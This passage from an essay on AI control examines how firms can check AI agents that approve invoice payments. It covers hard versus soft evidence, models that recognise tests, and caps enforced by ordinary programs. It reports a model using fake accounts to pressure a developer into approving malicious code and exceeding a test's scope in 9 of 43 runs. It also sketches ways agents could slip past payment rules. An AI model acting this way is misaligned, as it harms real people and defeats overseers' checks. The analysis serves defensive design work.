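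The firms could close this gap with another rule. The control program issues a signed receipt for every payment, so it could add up what a supplier has received in the past 90 days and require a report once the total exceeds €10,000. An agent could then split the work between two suppliers with the same owner. The firms would need a rule for that as well, and they can write rules only for tricks they have thought of.

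An agent may also pressure or persuade the people who supply the evidence. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI test to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, two approving reviews are among the conditions for releasing new software. A reviewer who gave in to pressure would still produce a genuine approval. The fund's agents should therefore be able to contact the surveyor only through a fixed form that leaves no room for persuasion.

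### What a checker can decide

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence into hard and soft. An event is hard evidence for a property if a deterministic, polynomial-time program can accept or reject the property by examining the event and outside records, without access to the agent's internal state. Any other evidence is soft, because it depends on whether what the model wrote is correct.

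A match between the account number on an invoice and the one in the supplier register is hard evidence, while an agent's explanation of why the contract covers the gutters is soft evidence. Ng's team examined 12 public agent systems, and only two documented a requirement for hard evidence before accepting a task as finished.

A signed test certificate is strong evidence that a model obtained a score, but whether the model is harmless depends on what it will do with future invoices and whether it would act against the firms given a good opportunity. No program can decide this by examining a vote, because a harmless model and a hostile one waiting for a larger invoice would send the same vote today. The firms would have to infer the model's aims from tests and whatever else they know about it.

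### How far current evidence goes

Developers have made such inferences in detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on how the company trained these models, and on tests of their alignment. For misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This second kind, such as a model that judges every invoice correctly except the largest, is the greatest danger to the fund.

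In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of a catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

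METR's reason for agreeing doesn't reassure the fund. A model that can't cause a catastrophe can still approve a false invoice, because doing so takes no more skill than approving a real one.

### Models that recognise tests

One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This would undermine any certificate based on tests.

The AISI test of Mythos 5 led to a dispute on this point. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree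 about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training, or the newer models could have noticed that they were being evaluated.

A signed certificate would show the same model hash, test hash and better score whether training had improved the new model's behaviour or the model had recognised the test. The firms can expect the model to behave better in the fund too only if training explains the higher score.

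The value of a perfect test score as evidence depends on how well the model can tell a test from real work, which no certificate records. Suppose the firms think there is a 1% chance that a model is hostile, and it correctly rejects all 50 bad invoices in a test. A harmless model would always do this. A hostile model that recognised every test would do the same, so the firms would have no reason to change their estimate. But if a hostile model failed to recognise one test in ten and approved the invoice each time, it would reject all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. A perfect score would then reduce the firms' estimate to about one in 20,000.

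The firms could make test invoices harder to tell from real ones by mixing them together, using real suppliers' names and formats, and having an ordinary program block the test payments after the vote. This would improve their estimate for a model that responds to signs of a test, but not for one that is activated by a secret trigger.

A model that believes it is being tested does not always behave better. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, some models attacked real systems while treating them as part of a simulation. A short test can also miss bad behaviour even when the model has no such belief. Mythos 5 stayed within the intended scope in 34 of its 43 runs, so an evaluator who ran the test only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

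### Which risks rules remove from the fund

An ordinary program applies the payment rules to every payment, after the agents have voted and before the money leaves. The rules don't depend on the model's goals or on whether it detects a test. The table shows what some rules would prevent and how a bad payment could still get past them.

| Risk | Rule a program can check | What could still go wrong |
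|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice twice | The invoice number is not in the list of payments | The supplier bills the same work under a new number |
| Paying into the wrong account | The account matches the signed supplier register | The register contains a false entry |
| Paying too much | The price matches the contract's price list | The invoice exaggerates the quantity |
| Paying for unfinished work | A surveyor has signed a report for this invoice | The surveyor is mistaken or dishonest |
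| Splitting an invoice to avoid the surveyor | A report is required once a supplier's 90-day total exceeds €10,000 | Several suppliers have the same owner |
| Paying for work outside the contract | The item's code is on the contract's list | The supplier describes other work under a listed code |

Rules can also limit the damage when every agent is wrong. Suppose the firms allow the fund to pay out a total of at most €10,000 a month without a surveyor's report. Even if all seven models approved every false invoice, the fund could lose no more than that each month unless somebody also falsified a report. A test score can't support such a limit, because it only helps estimate how often a model will be wrong.

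The limit holds only if the models can't change the program that enforces it. The firms would have to keep that program, its keys and the list of payments out of reach of the models' tools, just as they do with the counter. Identity attestation suits this program because it is short enough for each firm to read before approving its hash.

Strict rules can delay a payment that every firm wants to make. If a storm tears a hole in the roof on a Saturday night, the payment may have to wait until Monday, when the surveyor is available. The firms could let a person override the rule, but that person could be deceived or pressured too. They could also raise the limit and accept a larger possible loss.

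Some questions can't be reduced to rules. The firms could give every kind of repair a code and have the program compare it with the contract, but somebody still has to decide whether new gutters belong under "roof repairs". If the firms leave that decision to the agents, they need an estimate of how many agents might get it wrong at once.
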